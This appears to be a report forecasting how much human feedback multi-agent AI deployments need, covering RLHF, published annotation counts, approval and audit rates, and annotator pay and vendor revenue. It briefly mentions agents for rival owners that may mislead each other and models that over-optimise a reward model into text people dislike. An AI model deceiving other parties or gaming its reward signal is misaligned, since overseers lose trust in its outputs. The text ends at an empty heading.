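# Forecasting the human feedback that multi-agent AI deployments will need

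## What is human feedback, and what changes when AI agents interact?

Human feedback is any human judgement used to train, correct or approve an AI system. Examples include an annotator marking the better of two chatbot answers and a programmer clicking "allow" to let a coding tool delete a file. Each judgement takes a person's time and often costs money. Until recently, most human feedback went into assistants, where one model answers one person. Companies now also run agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. Some agents give each other work, edit the same files or deal with each other on behalf of different owners. A forecast of the human feedback these deployments need has to estimate how many judgements of each kind people must make, and whether the people able to make them have enough time.

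### The forms of feedback

Most training of language models on human judgements uses comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and rates them on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers often keep only which answer was preferred. The preferred answer may be incorrect, because it only has to be better than the other one.

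A rating scores a single output, for instance from 1 to 5 or with a thumbs up or down on a chatbot's reply. In a demonstration, a person produces the right behaviour, such as an ideal answer for the model to imitate. A correction changes something the system has done or is about to do. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers on such methods. One of its running examples is a household robot in a new home, whose owners might show it where things go or comment when it puts them somewhere else. Metz and colleagues think that comparisons, though popular, are a very limited way to tell a machine what one wants.

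A written rubric is a list of criteria for one task. In an example that Lambert reproduces, the task is to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit. The rubric requires exactly five, each from a different culture and period, and adds softer principles about clear and engaging language. An AI model usually scores the answers and often drafts the rubric too, so people may contribute to the criteria without judging any individual answer. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and comparisons as the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks without verifiable answers. When a program can verify the answer, for example with a unit test or a proof checker, developers can use that automatic check instead of human judgement.

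Approvals and audits are used mostly in deployed systems. An approval is a person's yes or no before an agent acts. An audit is a person's later review of a sampled action or of a run, which is the full record of what an agent or group of agents did on one task. An escalation is a request by the agent, or by a program that monitors it, for a person to decide. Each of these counts as one judgement, but judgements take very different amounts of work. Choosing between two short replies counts the same as giving a verdict on a run that lasted hours.

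### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) used people's comparisons of responses to shape the manner of today's assistants. In an example from Lambert, a user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking.

1. Developers start with a raw language model, which can only continue text, and train it on questions with good answers. It now replies to the panicking user, where before it might have carried on writing the user's message.
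2. The model writes two replies. One is blunt: practise a few times, sleep, stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress and suggests one quick run-through before resting. An annotator picks the warmer reply. Developers gather many such comparisons and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how people would score a reply. It puts out a single number, and the wider the gap between two replies' numbers, the better the odds that people prefer the higher one.
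3. The model writes a batch of new replies to this and other prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to where it started. The reward model is only a stand-in for people, and a model that chases its score too hard ends up with text that scores well and that people would not like.

Nobody has to read the replies in the third step, so developers can use a limited number of comparisons to train the model on a much larger number of practice replies. Developers now combine RLHF with AI feedback, in which an AI model judges replies in place of a person, and with training on automatic checks. Both allow more training from the same number of human judgements.

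According to Lambert, comparisons work best when annotators judge outputs from the same family of models that the developers are training, so a new generation of models tends to need new comparisons. Standard RLHF also assumes that the model's reply has no influence on the next prompt. This simplification is tolerable for an assistant that answers questions, but it suits an agent less well, because each action changes the situation in which the agent takes the next one. When several agents work together, one agent's output also becomes another agent's prompt.

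### Feedback in training and feedback in deployment

Human judgements made during training change the model itself, so the developer pays for them once and every copy of the model uses the result. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers can spread training costs in general over millions of instances because software is so easy to duplicate. A judgement made during deployment settles only one action in one run, so somebody has to judge again when the agent reaches its next action or another copy faces the same one.

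Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined tool calls, the individual actions of agents that customers build on its Claude models. On the simplest tasks, 87% of the calls had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Anthropic thinks one likely reason is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Another is that experienced users, who may bring the harder tasks, also give agents more freedom. Agents also escalate to humans for recurring reasons. When Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code, stopped work by itself, 35% of the stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches and 11% were to get approval or confirmation.

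Claude Code originally asked its users to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that these prompts required developers to make dozens or hundreds of important security decisions every day. Under the new default, which covers most individual and team plans, an automated check reviews each action. Manual approval returns if the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. Training doesn't put comparable pressure on annotators, because a verdict on the reply to the panicking user stays in the model however many people later use it.

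The boundary between training feedback and deployment feedback is a little blurred, because a company can train its next model on its users' approvals and thumbs-down clicks. Training feedback also has to be collected again for each generation of models, because comparisons become outdated. But if a company doubles the number of copies it runs, its training feedback stays the same while its deployment feedback doubles, unless people check a smaller share of what the agents do.

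### Four arrangements of agents

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines a multi-agent system as one in which multiple agents can affect what each other does or knows. Two agents that edit the same calendar meet this definition, but a million copies of a chatbot that talk to a million strangers do not.

In the simplest deployment, one assistant interacts only with its user and its tools. The user sees the request and the result, and is often the person best placed to judge both.

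A lead agent with helpers adds delegation. The lead splits up a task, writes an instruction for each helper and takes back a result, so a bad instruction or a careless reading of the result can now spoil the work. In the basic form, each helper deals only with the lead, so nine helpers add only nine links. Anthropic documents helpers of this kind in Claude Code, though some of them can also message each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that current agents can work together efficiently as long as each can treat the others like tools, with well-defined inputs and outputs.

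Peer agents with one owner have no such hierarchy. They message each other directly or change things that the others rely on, and ten of them form 45 possible pairs. Claude Code also offers such teams, with a shared task list. The teammates share one working copy of the files, so Anthropic advises users to assign each teammate different files. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026), 1,000 agents with a shared database reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Most of their 499,500 possible pairs need never exchange a message, but one agent's database entry can change what any of the others does next. The owner still controls every agent and can in principle inspect all the records and train the whole team together.

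That stops being true when agents act for different principals, the people or organisations they represent. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent bargain with each other, and may compete or mislead. They sometimes meet on a platform with agreed rules and sometimes on the open internet, where Reid and colleagues find no central authority. Each principal can directly inspect and correct only its own side. Even agents taught to serve their principals well can come into conflict when their principals' interests diverge, as Hammond and colleagues point out.

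It is unclear how common the larger arrangements are. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately connected agents to each other. The main exception was coding tools that launch their own helpers. The 1,000-agent team came from a leading developer a few months later and is probably not typical of what other firms run.

### Equilibrium and coverage, with two agents

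Suppose two companies each have an agent that books time on the same test machine. An agent can share, by booking one slot, or grab, by booking every open slot. The table gives invented values for what each outcome is worth to the two companies. In the middle column, there is no penalty for booking. In the right-hand column, the machine's owner deducts two points from any agent that grabs.

| First agent, second agent | Free booking | Charge for grabbing |
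|---|---|---|
| share, share | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| grab, share | 4, 1 | 2, 1 |
| share, grab | 1, 4 | 1, 2 |
| grab, grab | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. With free booking, "both share" is not an equilibrium, because either agent can move from 3 points to 4 by grabbing. "Both grab" is an equilibrium, because an agent that returns to sharing alone drops from 2 to 1. Both companies would be better off if both agents shared, so an equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good. The charge reverses this result. An agent that stops sharing now falls from 3 to 2, so "both share" is an equilibrium.

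Coverage is how well a dataset represents the behaviour someone wants to draw a conclusion about. If annotators have only seen runs in which both agents shared, no number of extra judgements of those runs would show whether the sharing will last, because the runs look the same in both columns, 3 points each. The answer is in the rows where one agent grabs and the other does not.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version of this for learning from a fixed set of comparisons. Earlier work had shown that a single agent can learn the best policy from data that cover only that policy. Zhang and colleagues showed that with several agents, data that cover only the equilibrium are not enough, but data that also cover every departure from it by a single agent are. This condition, which they call unilateral coverage, means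 covering three of the four rows in the right-hand column. Covering everything the agents could jointly do would also work, but *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) notes that this is rarely possible in practice. In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, each pair of runs also has a separate preference label for each agent, since a run in which the first agent grabs may please one company and annoy the other.

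This result does not apply to every group of agents. An owner whose agents all pursue one goal can, in principle, treat the team as a single large agent and ask people which of two team runs went better, but the two companies with the test machine cannot.

### The account to balance

Over a year, human feedback is sufficient if

$$g \cdot J \cdot t \;+\; N \cdot a \cdot f \cdot u \;\le\; H$$

The first product is the time people spend on teaching, where *g* is the number of training rounds, *J* is the number of judgements per round, and *t* is the hours per judgement. The second is the time they spend on checking, where *N* is the number of running agents, *a* is the number of actions per agent, *f* is the share of actions that a person judges, and *u* is the hours per check. On the right, *H* is the hours people can supply.

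*N* appears only in the checking term, so extra copies of a stand-alone assistant don't increase the human feedback needed for teaching. Interaction between agents can increase the feedback needed for both teaching and checking. *J* may rise because the data have to cover what happens when one agent departs from the expected pattern, and *u* may rise because a reviewer may have to follow several agents to understand one action. AI feedback and automatic checks lower *J* and *f*. Owners can also choose *f* to some extent, because step-by-step approval requires a person to review every action, while an audit covers only a sample.

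*H* is the least uniform of these quantities. Reid and colleagues give law as an example of a field where only a qualified practitioner can verify an agent's work. Spare hours from general annotators can't make up for a shortage of lawyers, so the inequality has to hold separately for each kind of judgement. A deployment can fail it in one field even when people in other fields have time to spare.

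## How much human feedback has gone into single assistants since 2017?

Developers have published figures relevant to the teaching term of that inequality, *g · J · t*. The number of human judgements they reported grew from 5,500 for an Atari game in 2017 to 1.4 million for a chatbot in 2023. Most figures since then are much smaller, partly because people have moved to work that a count of judgements leaves out.

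### The published counts

The earliest figures come from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on people's choices between two video clips, each one or two seconds long. Contractors needed three to five seconds per choice. After 700 choices per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots that learned from the task's true score. With 5,500 choices per game, the Atari programs matched or beat score-based training on some games, but on Qbert they never got past the first level. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which they had no score, by making 900 choices themselves in under an hour.

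OpenAI then applied the method to text. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues hired annotators to pick the better of two short summaries of a Reddit post, and collected 64,832 comparisons. OpenAI next built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that follows general instructions. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), about 40 contractors wrote some 13,000 demonstrations and ranked four to nine outputs for each of 33,207 prompts.

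For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic asked crowdworkers to chat with a model and choose between two replies at every turn. In some conversations the workers asked for help, and in others they tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the more harmful one. The five batches of data total about 162,000 comparisons (44,000 + 42,000 + 52,000 + 2,000 + 22,000). At one stage, roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data.

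Meta's count for its Llama 2 chat models was almost nine times as high. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons, collected in weekly batches, and 27,540 demonstrations. Meta stopped buying demonstrations after its researchers compared 180 of them with the model's own answers, found that the model's answers were often competitive, and decided that comparisons were a better use of annotators' time. The reward models were still improving when the last comparisons came in.

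A year later NVIDIA used far less human feedback. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes about 20,000 human-annotated items, half demonstrations and half preference data. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) then released a larger NVIDIA dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, with 40,476 pairs of answers. Three to five annotators judged each pair, and more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part.

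| Year | Source | What people did | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | compared clips of a simulated robot | 700 per task |
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | compared clips of an Atari game | 5,500 per game |
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | compared clips of backflips | 900 |
| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | compared two summaries | 64,832 |
| 2022 | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | ranked four to nine outputs | 33,207 rankings |
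| 2022 | Bai and colleagues | compared two chat replies | about 162,000 |
| 2023 | *Llama 2* | compared two chat replies | 1,418,091 |
| 2024 | *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* | wrote demonstrations, judged answers | about 20,000 |
| 2025 | Wang and colleagues | compared two answers, three to five people per pair | 40,476 pairs |

### Growth from 2020 to 2023

From the Reddit summaries to Llama 2, the count rose about 22-fold in three years:

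$$\frac{1{,}418{,}091}{64{,}832} \approx 21.9 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 21.9^{1/3} \approx 2.8$$

That is a 2.8-fold increase per year, or 3.0-fold using the 34 months between the two papers. It is a poor basis for a forecast because it compares an OpenAI project on summaries with a Meta project on chat. Much of the rise may come from the wider task or from a different company's budget.

The growth estimate depends almost as much on how comparisons are counted. Meta's table of earlier datasets lists the OpenAI summary data at 176,625 comparisons, 2.7 times the figure in the original paper. Starting from that count lowers the estimate to 2.0 times a year.

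InstructGPT is even harder to compare, because each of its 33,207 rankings covers between four and nine outputs. A ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the total is between about 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs. OpenAI's figure roughly halved between 2020 and 2022 if one counts rankings, but it at least tripled, and may have grown 18-fold, if one counts pairs. Pairs from the same ranking also overlap a great deal, and the reward model overfitted when OpenAI shuffled them together as if they were separate data.

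Anthropic's total of 162,000 is also incomplete. Bai and colleagues left out every comparison in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect such data, reports that Anthropic first trained these reward models on comparisons from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, using the communities' upvotes as the signal. The total also excludes those votes, though they were human judgements.

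The trend's first prediction was also wrong. One more year of growth at 2.8 times would have meant about 4 million comparisons for a 2024 model, but NVIDIA used about 200 times fewer items. NVIDIA and Meta made different choices and neither represents the whole industry, so this gap doesn't show that human feedback collapsed. Meta kept collecting it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, each with new human preferences, and annotators sometimes rewrote the better answer as well as choosing it.

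The biggest gap in the table is recent data from the companies with the strongest models. Its latest figures from OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2022, and it has no row for Google. Outsiders can't tell from the table whether these companies' current models were trained on ten thousand human judgements or ten million.

### The turn after 2023

The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* calls collecting good data from humans "a time-consuming and costly endeavor", which is why NVIDIA used models instead. Models wrote most of the prompts and answers, and also ranked the answers. This process produced more than 98% of the examples for fine-tuning and preference training, or more than 49 synthetic examples for each human one. Human judgement still shaped the synthetic data indirectly, because a reward model trained on the human preference data filtered and ranked much of it.

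*ALMA* (2024) describes a similar experiment on Meta's Llama 3 base model. Eleven rounds of training with fewer than 10,000 labelled items in total brought the model close to Meta's Llama 3 Instruct on five benchmarks. The researchers put this at less than 1% of the usual human annotation, which implies they assumed a usual total of roughly a million items. However, AI judges scored the models, and people might still see a difference between them.

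More recent reports describe training that relies little on comparisons. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports over 18 million fine-tuning samples, most of them from other models. It also lists about 350,000 tasks for reinforcement learning, including 135,000 multiple-choice questions, 121,000 mathematics problems, 49,000 instruction-following tasks and 22,000 programming problems. Automatic checks or AI judges grade the attempts. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), this kind of training is the primary reinforcement-learning stage. RLHF follows as a separate stage, to improve how the model follows instructions and interacts with people.

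Even that later stage may not need new judgements. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA reused the RLHF data of Nemotron 3 Nano, which consist of HelpSteer3, some synthetic safety data and part of a public set of votes from Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors ask two models a question and vote for the better answer. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports around 240,000 votes from over 90,000 users by January 2024. These visitors were judging answers to their own questions, and developers can reuse their votes for successive models.

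A large number of preference pairs is no longer a sign of much human work. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) follows the published recipe of Olmo 3, an open model family, with 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 pairs of accepted and rejected answers. These pairs have the same form whether a person or a model chose the accepted answer, so only the dataset's documentation can show which it was.

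Human annotation hasn't stopped, though. Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists, even though they could have used the strongest models available instead. NVIDIA's own preference data had just grown more than fourfold, from 9,125 samples in the previous release. The work had also become harder. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, and code annotators needed software engineering experience. The conversation an annotator had to read before judging averaged 2,638 characters, up from 711.

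### From labels to tasks and environments

Experts now spend a good deal of time writing tasks and the standards for success, and a program or an AI judge then applies those standards. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, 2026) describes this in detail. Mehta and Chen work for Surge AI, which built the five datasets they tested, so they have an interest in showing that expert-built tasks are useful.

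In their coding dataset, an expert writes a request for a change to a real software project, and the model earns a reward only if its code passes every hidden test. In a second dataset, the agent works inside a simulated company with mail, chat, a calendar, tickets and files. A rubric lists what the agent must achieve and what it must leave alone, and an AI judge inspects the state of the company afterwards. The agent gets no reward if it makes a forbidden change. The chart dataset pairs a professional chart with a question and an expert's answer. None of these datasets requires people to compare two outputs. The trained models gained between 4.5 and 13.8 points on twelve benchmarks.

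Rubrics are easy to get wrong. One of the benchmarks, also from Surge AI, asks questions about long documents and has published rubrics. AI agents audited these rubrics, judged 49 of the criteria broken, and re-graded another 27 with a clearer instruction. With those corrections, the measured gain rose from 13.8 to 18.6 points. A faulty criterion in a training rubric would do more damage than a faulty comparison, because the judge would apply it to every attempt at the task. Budgets for rubrics should therefore include time for checking them.

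An environment can also take a lot of work to build but contain few tasks. One environment for Nemotron 3 Nano imitates an office, with five databases and 26 tools, and has only 690 tasks. In a table of dataset sizes, it would look trivial next to 135,000 multiple-choice questions that a model generated from reference documents.

Some of this work may pass to models. In *Autodata* (2026), AI agents write a question from a legal document, along with a rubric for grading answers. They try the question on a weak and a strong model, look at where the scores differ, and revise it for up to 15 rounds. So the move to rubrics may not keep experts as busy as they are now.

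### Hours instead of labels

Suppose a lawyer writes one task with a rubric of 20 criteria, and a model attempts the task 1,000 times during training. An AI judge that grades every attempt on each criterion makes 20,000 judgments. The number of human labels is zero, whether the lawyer spent four hours or forty on the rubric.

Counting labels per model is also misleading when several models share data. HelpSteer3 was used for both Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron-Cascade 2. Counting all 40,476 pairs for each model counts the same work twice, but counting only new labels makes the second model appear to have needed no human annotators. The number of pairs also understates the work, because at least three annotators judged each pair, giving more than 121,000 judgements, each with a short written reason.

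The effort that a single judgement takes varies most of all. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), annotators read records of AI agents at work and decided whether each agent had met a stated requirement. The coding runs commonly had dozens of turns and sometimes as many as 180, and annotators had to understand Python, Linux and the project in question. The labelling took about 500 person-hours. In that time, the contractors of 2017 could have made 450,000 comparisons at four seconds each.

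Hours of human work, broken down by qualification, would be a much better measure. They would cover rubrics and environments as well as comparisons, and they fit the inequality, where an expert-written task can count as one unit of *J* with a large *t*. Spending is the next best measure, and companies are more likely to have recorded it, but it doesn't separate hours worked from rates of pay.

Few of the sources in the table give enough information to convert labels into hours of work. Christiano and colleagues are an exception, with about five hours for 5,000 labels. Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons would take 24,000 hours at one minute each and 118,000 hours at five minutes. Both timings are assumptions, so a forecast of hours based on Llama 2 has a fivefold uncertainty even before it accounts for agents.

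### From one assistant to a group

None of these counts covers runs in which several agents interacted. Even the 500 hours went into agents working on research or coding tasks, with no group behaviour to judge. The record still helps somewhat in forecasting feedback for groups, mainly by showing how much feedback a company can collect and how often it has to collect more.

Meta showed that one company can gather more than a million comparisons when each is fairly short and many people can make them. If developers can split a group of agents' behaviour into short pieces that many people can judge, the amount of feedback needed is unlikely to stop them on its own.

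Evidence that human feedback needs renewing during training dates back to 2017. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the beginning of training, some Pong players learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. Meta collected new comparisons before each new version of Llama 2 because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy once the chat model's answers change. In a group, an agent's situation also changes whenever another agent learns something new, so judgements of groups will probably go out of date at least as fast, though none of these experiments tested this.

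The 1.4 million comparisons all concern one assistant's replies, so they include none of the single-agent departures that Zhang and colleagues' coverage condition requires. The history of chatbots also doesn't show how many such departures there are, and so doesn't show how many judgements a group needs.

The time per judgement is also uncertain. In the 2017 experiments, evaluation time was roughly proportional to clip length, once clips were long enough for people to understand the situation. If the same held for written records, a run with ten agents would take about ten times as long to read as a run with one.

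The record is no help in estimating the checking term, *N · a · f · u*, because every figure in the table is for judgements used in training.

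## What does a human judgement cost, and who supplies it?

AI developers buy much of their training feedback from companies that recruit people and pay them by the hour. A generalist's comparison now costs perhaps $1 to $5, and a task that takes an expert a day to write can cost $1,500 including review. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, or less than a cent each.

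### From recruitment to a finished judgement

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of a feature on data workers, follows Katya (not her real name), who had moved into content marketing just before AI automated much of it. She applied to Mercor, a company that finds professionals to produce training data, and an AI interviewer questioned her about her CV. A few weeks later, Mercor offered her work if she signed a contract, passed a background check and installed monitoring software on her computer.

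Katya then joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were writing questions that a user might ask a chatbot, along with an ideal answer to each and a detailed list of what made it ideal. One task took hours, and other workers reviewed it afterwards. Nobody told her whose AI she was training. The project stopped after two days, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. Her next job was to rate real users' conversations with a chatbot, for instance on whether it had followed instructions and used a suitable tone. The introductory call began on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract.

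According to Contrary Research, an investor's research site, applicants to Data Annotation, the recruiting arm of the vendor Surge AI, take tests that imitate the work. Surge later mixes hidden quizzes into their tasks and has people review some of the results by hand.

Comparisons are short enough that developers can check them by having several people judge the same pair and seeing how far they agree. In HelpSteer3, at least three people judged each pair. If the judges disagree, the developer can drop the pair or pay for more opinions. Either way, the price of a usable comparison includes judgements that the developer throws away.

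Some of the cost of human judgement doesn't appear on the invoice. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists the workers' problems as including unpaid training and waiting for work, and unclear standards for evaluating what they do.

The best evidence on how the rest is divided comes from Mercor's leaked accounts. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, reports that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. So when a developer spends $15, about $10 goes to the people who do the work, and the other $5 has to cover recruitment, software, Mercor's own staff and any profit. Surge doesn't publish its split, but Contrary Research says Surge charges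 between 50% more and ten times as much as competitors, so its annotators may well get a smaller share.

### Hourly pay

Expert rates have become very high in some fields. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, gives examples from recruiters' advertisements in October 2026. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* covers a wider sample of 3,988 open roles that stated an hourly rate on 4 December 2026.

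| Date | Work | Advertised pay per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | generalists at Data Annotation | $25–50 | Contrary Research |
| August 2026 | engineering, law, medicine and finance specialists at Data Annotation | $75–150 | Contrary Research |
| October 2026 | software engineers | up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| October 2026 | condensed matter physicists | $170 | PYMNTS |
| October 2026 | civil rights attorneys | up to $400 | PYMNTS |
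| December 2026 | mathematics and science, open to US residents | $90 | AITraining.jobs |

The choice of platform can affect advertised pay more than the field does. In law, medicine and finance, Surge advertised a median of $300 an hour to US residents, while Volga Partners, a smaller platform, advertised $24. Part of this 12.5-fold gap probably arises because the category combines different jobs, from experienced surgeon to junior bookkeeper. But in the typical kind of work, the best-paying platform still advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one.

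Location widens the range further. Contrary Research estimates that many of Surge's competitors, which hire in poorer countries, pay about $5 an hour. A developer that needs only fluent English can therefore pay far less than one that needs American lawyers.

All of these are advertised rates. Someone who is paid $50 an hour for ten hours of work, but also spends five unpaid hours training and waiting, earns about $33 an hour.

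### What one million dollars buys

Suppose a developer spends $1 million and two-thirds of it reaches the people who do the work, as at Mercor. Generalists earn $40 an hour and need five minutes per comparison. Experts earn $100 an hour, and one expert takes eight hours to write a task that a second expert takes two hours to review. The timings are assumptions, and so is applying Mercor's split to every kind of work.

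| Purchase | Pay per hour | Working time each | Cost each | Number for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| comparison, one generalist | $40 | 5 minutes | $5 | 200,000 |
| comparison, three generalists | $40 | 15 minutes | $15 | about 66,700 |
| hour of an expert's time | $100 | 1 hour | $150 | about 6,700 |
| expert-written task | $100 | 10 hours | $1,500 | about 670 |
| task written by attorneys at the top rate | $400 | 10 hours | $6,000 | about 170 |

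The cost in the first row depends most on how long each comparison takes. If the replies are short and a comparison takes one minute, the cost falls to $1 and the same budget buys a million comparisons. Lambert's textbook gives a similar range, from about $1 to more than $10 for one piece of human preference data. At $5 each, the 1.4 million comparisons behind Llama 2 would have cost about $7 million, which a company the size of Meta could easily afford.

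Rejection adds more to the price of an expert task than to that of a comparison, because a rejected task wastes ten hours of work and a rejected comparison wastes five minutes. If reviewers reject one task in five, the developer is left with about 530 usable tasks at nearly $1,900 each.

One expert-written task costs as much as 300 single comparisons. It can still be good value, because it can be used for thousands of training attempts. However, 670 tasks, which cost about as much as 200,000 comparisons, could easily miss an entire kind of behaviour, while the comparisons could cover a very wide range of situations.

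### The companies and the people who work for them

Most of the money passes through a few vendors. Nguyen (2025), in *Meet Edwin Chen, MIT graduate and youngest billionaire*, cites Forbes's figure of $1.2 billion for Surge's 2024 revenue. Scale AI, an older rival, took in $870 million that year and just under $1 billion in 2025, according to Forbes. Scale's revenue is no longer a clean measure of the market, because the company has turned towards building AI applications for companies and governments.

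The newer vendors have grown much faster. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it came from companies that make foundation models. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, had annualized AI-training revenue of nearly $1 billion by spring 2026, up from $550 million in January. A year earlier, it was at most $10 million.

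Estimates of the whole market differ widely. Contrary Research quotes $2.6 billion for 2026, which can't be right if Mercor and Handshake alone had combined revenue of about $3 billion a year by the summer. willdepue, in *A Stargate for Data*, puts spending across all vendors at roughly $7 billion a year, excluding the developers' internal work. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that Mercor's revenue had reached $3 billion a year by the end of October 2026, and Moreau (2026), in *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*, puts Surge's 2025 revenue at $1.4 billion. With Scale and Handshake at about $1 billion each, the four add up to about $6.4 billion, so $7 billion is plausible and may already be a little low. But those figures cover different years and mix full-year revenue with one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

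The workforce sizes that companies claim are much less useful. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, says that Mercor, which he runs, has more than five million experts in its network. The company says about 30,000 people work in a given week, or 0.6% of that. Two-thirds of its revenue for the first half of 2026 is about $409 million, so five million people would have earned about $80 each in six months. Most of them must have done very little work or none. Surge's founder counts over a million contractors, and the same caution applies.

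If 30,000 people a week shared the $409 million over half a year, each earned about $525 a week, which is pay for roughly five hours at $100 an hour or ten at $50. At those rates, Mercor supplied 4 to 8 million hours of work, about as much as 4,000 to 8,000 full-time workers would in the same period.

The same arithmetic gives a rough value for part of *H*, the hours people can supply. If two-thirds of $7 billion reaches annotators, it pays for about 47 million hours a year at $100 an hour, or 117 million at $40. Even the higher figure equals the work of fewer than 60,000 full-time employees. These figures leave out developers' own staff and nearly all the checking of deployed agents, which is done by users and employees whose time data vendors don't bill for.

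### Human data against compute

Before the current boom, Christiano and colleagues estimated that computing cost about $25 for the Atari program whose human feedback cost $36. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, made a similar comparison for the whole industry in 2024.

One comparison found that data labelling cost about 3.1 times as much as training compute. The labelling figure is the sum of revenue estimates for the major data-labelling companies, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox. The compute figure is the total reported cost of training six leading models released in 2024, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1-405B.

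The two totals don't cover the same things. The first includes everything the vendors sold, to any buyer and for any model. The second includes only the final training run of each of six models. Zhu and Kang acknowledge that it leaves out data centre construction and the research before a final run. Counting experiments and abandoned runs would reverse the result if developers spent a little over twice as much on them as on the final runs. Vendor revenue also leaves out the annotators whom developers employ directly, and including their pay would widen the gap.

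Their growth figure is harder to believe. They report that labelling costs rose 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, against 1.3-fold for compute, and attribute much of the rise to Mercor. But Surge and Scale together took in $2.07 billion in 2024. If total spending had risen 88-fold, the whole industry would have earned about $24 million the year before, which is far too little for a company of Scale's size. The figure may be an average of the companies' separate growth rates, which would count a tiny start-up as much as a large company.

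Two smaller cases avoid some of these problems because the developers published both their compute costs and the amount of data. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about $500,000 of compute and 140,000 samples for its reinforcement learning. At an assumed $100 per sample, the data would cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the compute. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, used $360 of compute and 600 examples, which would cost $60,000 at the same price.

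The $100 price is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it much. For MiniMax-M1, human data would cost more than compute at any price above $3.57 per sample, which is less than the price of a five-minute comparison. Whether people wrote the samples matters much more, because Zhu and Kang's price applies only if a person labelled each one, and developers can often get samples from another model.

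Kandpal and Raffel (2025) reach a far higher ratio by estimating the cost of paying people to write all the text that models learn from. For 64 models released between 2016 and 2024, they estimate that this would cost between 10 and 1,000 times as much as training. The estimate is of little use for budgeting feedback because nobody has paid this amount, since most of the text came from existing books, websites and code.

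Zhu and Kang's comparison supports a narrower conclusion than their title: by 2024, feedback had become a large cost relative to a single training run. It was still small relative to AI companies' total hardware spending. Contrary Research puts the 2026 capital spending of the five largest American cloud and data-centre companies at nearly $700 billion, about a hundred times the $7 billion estimate for data.

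### Free judgements from users

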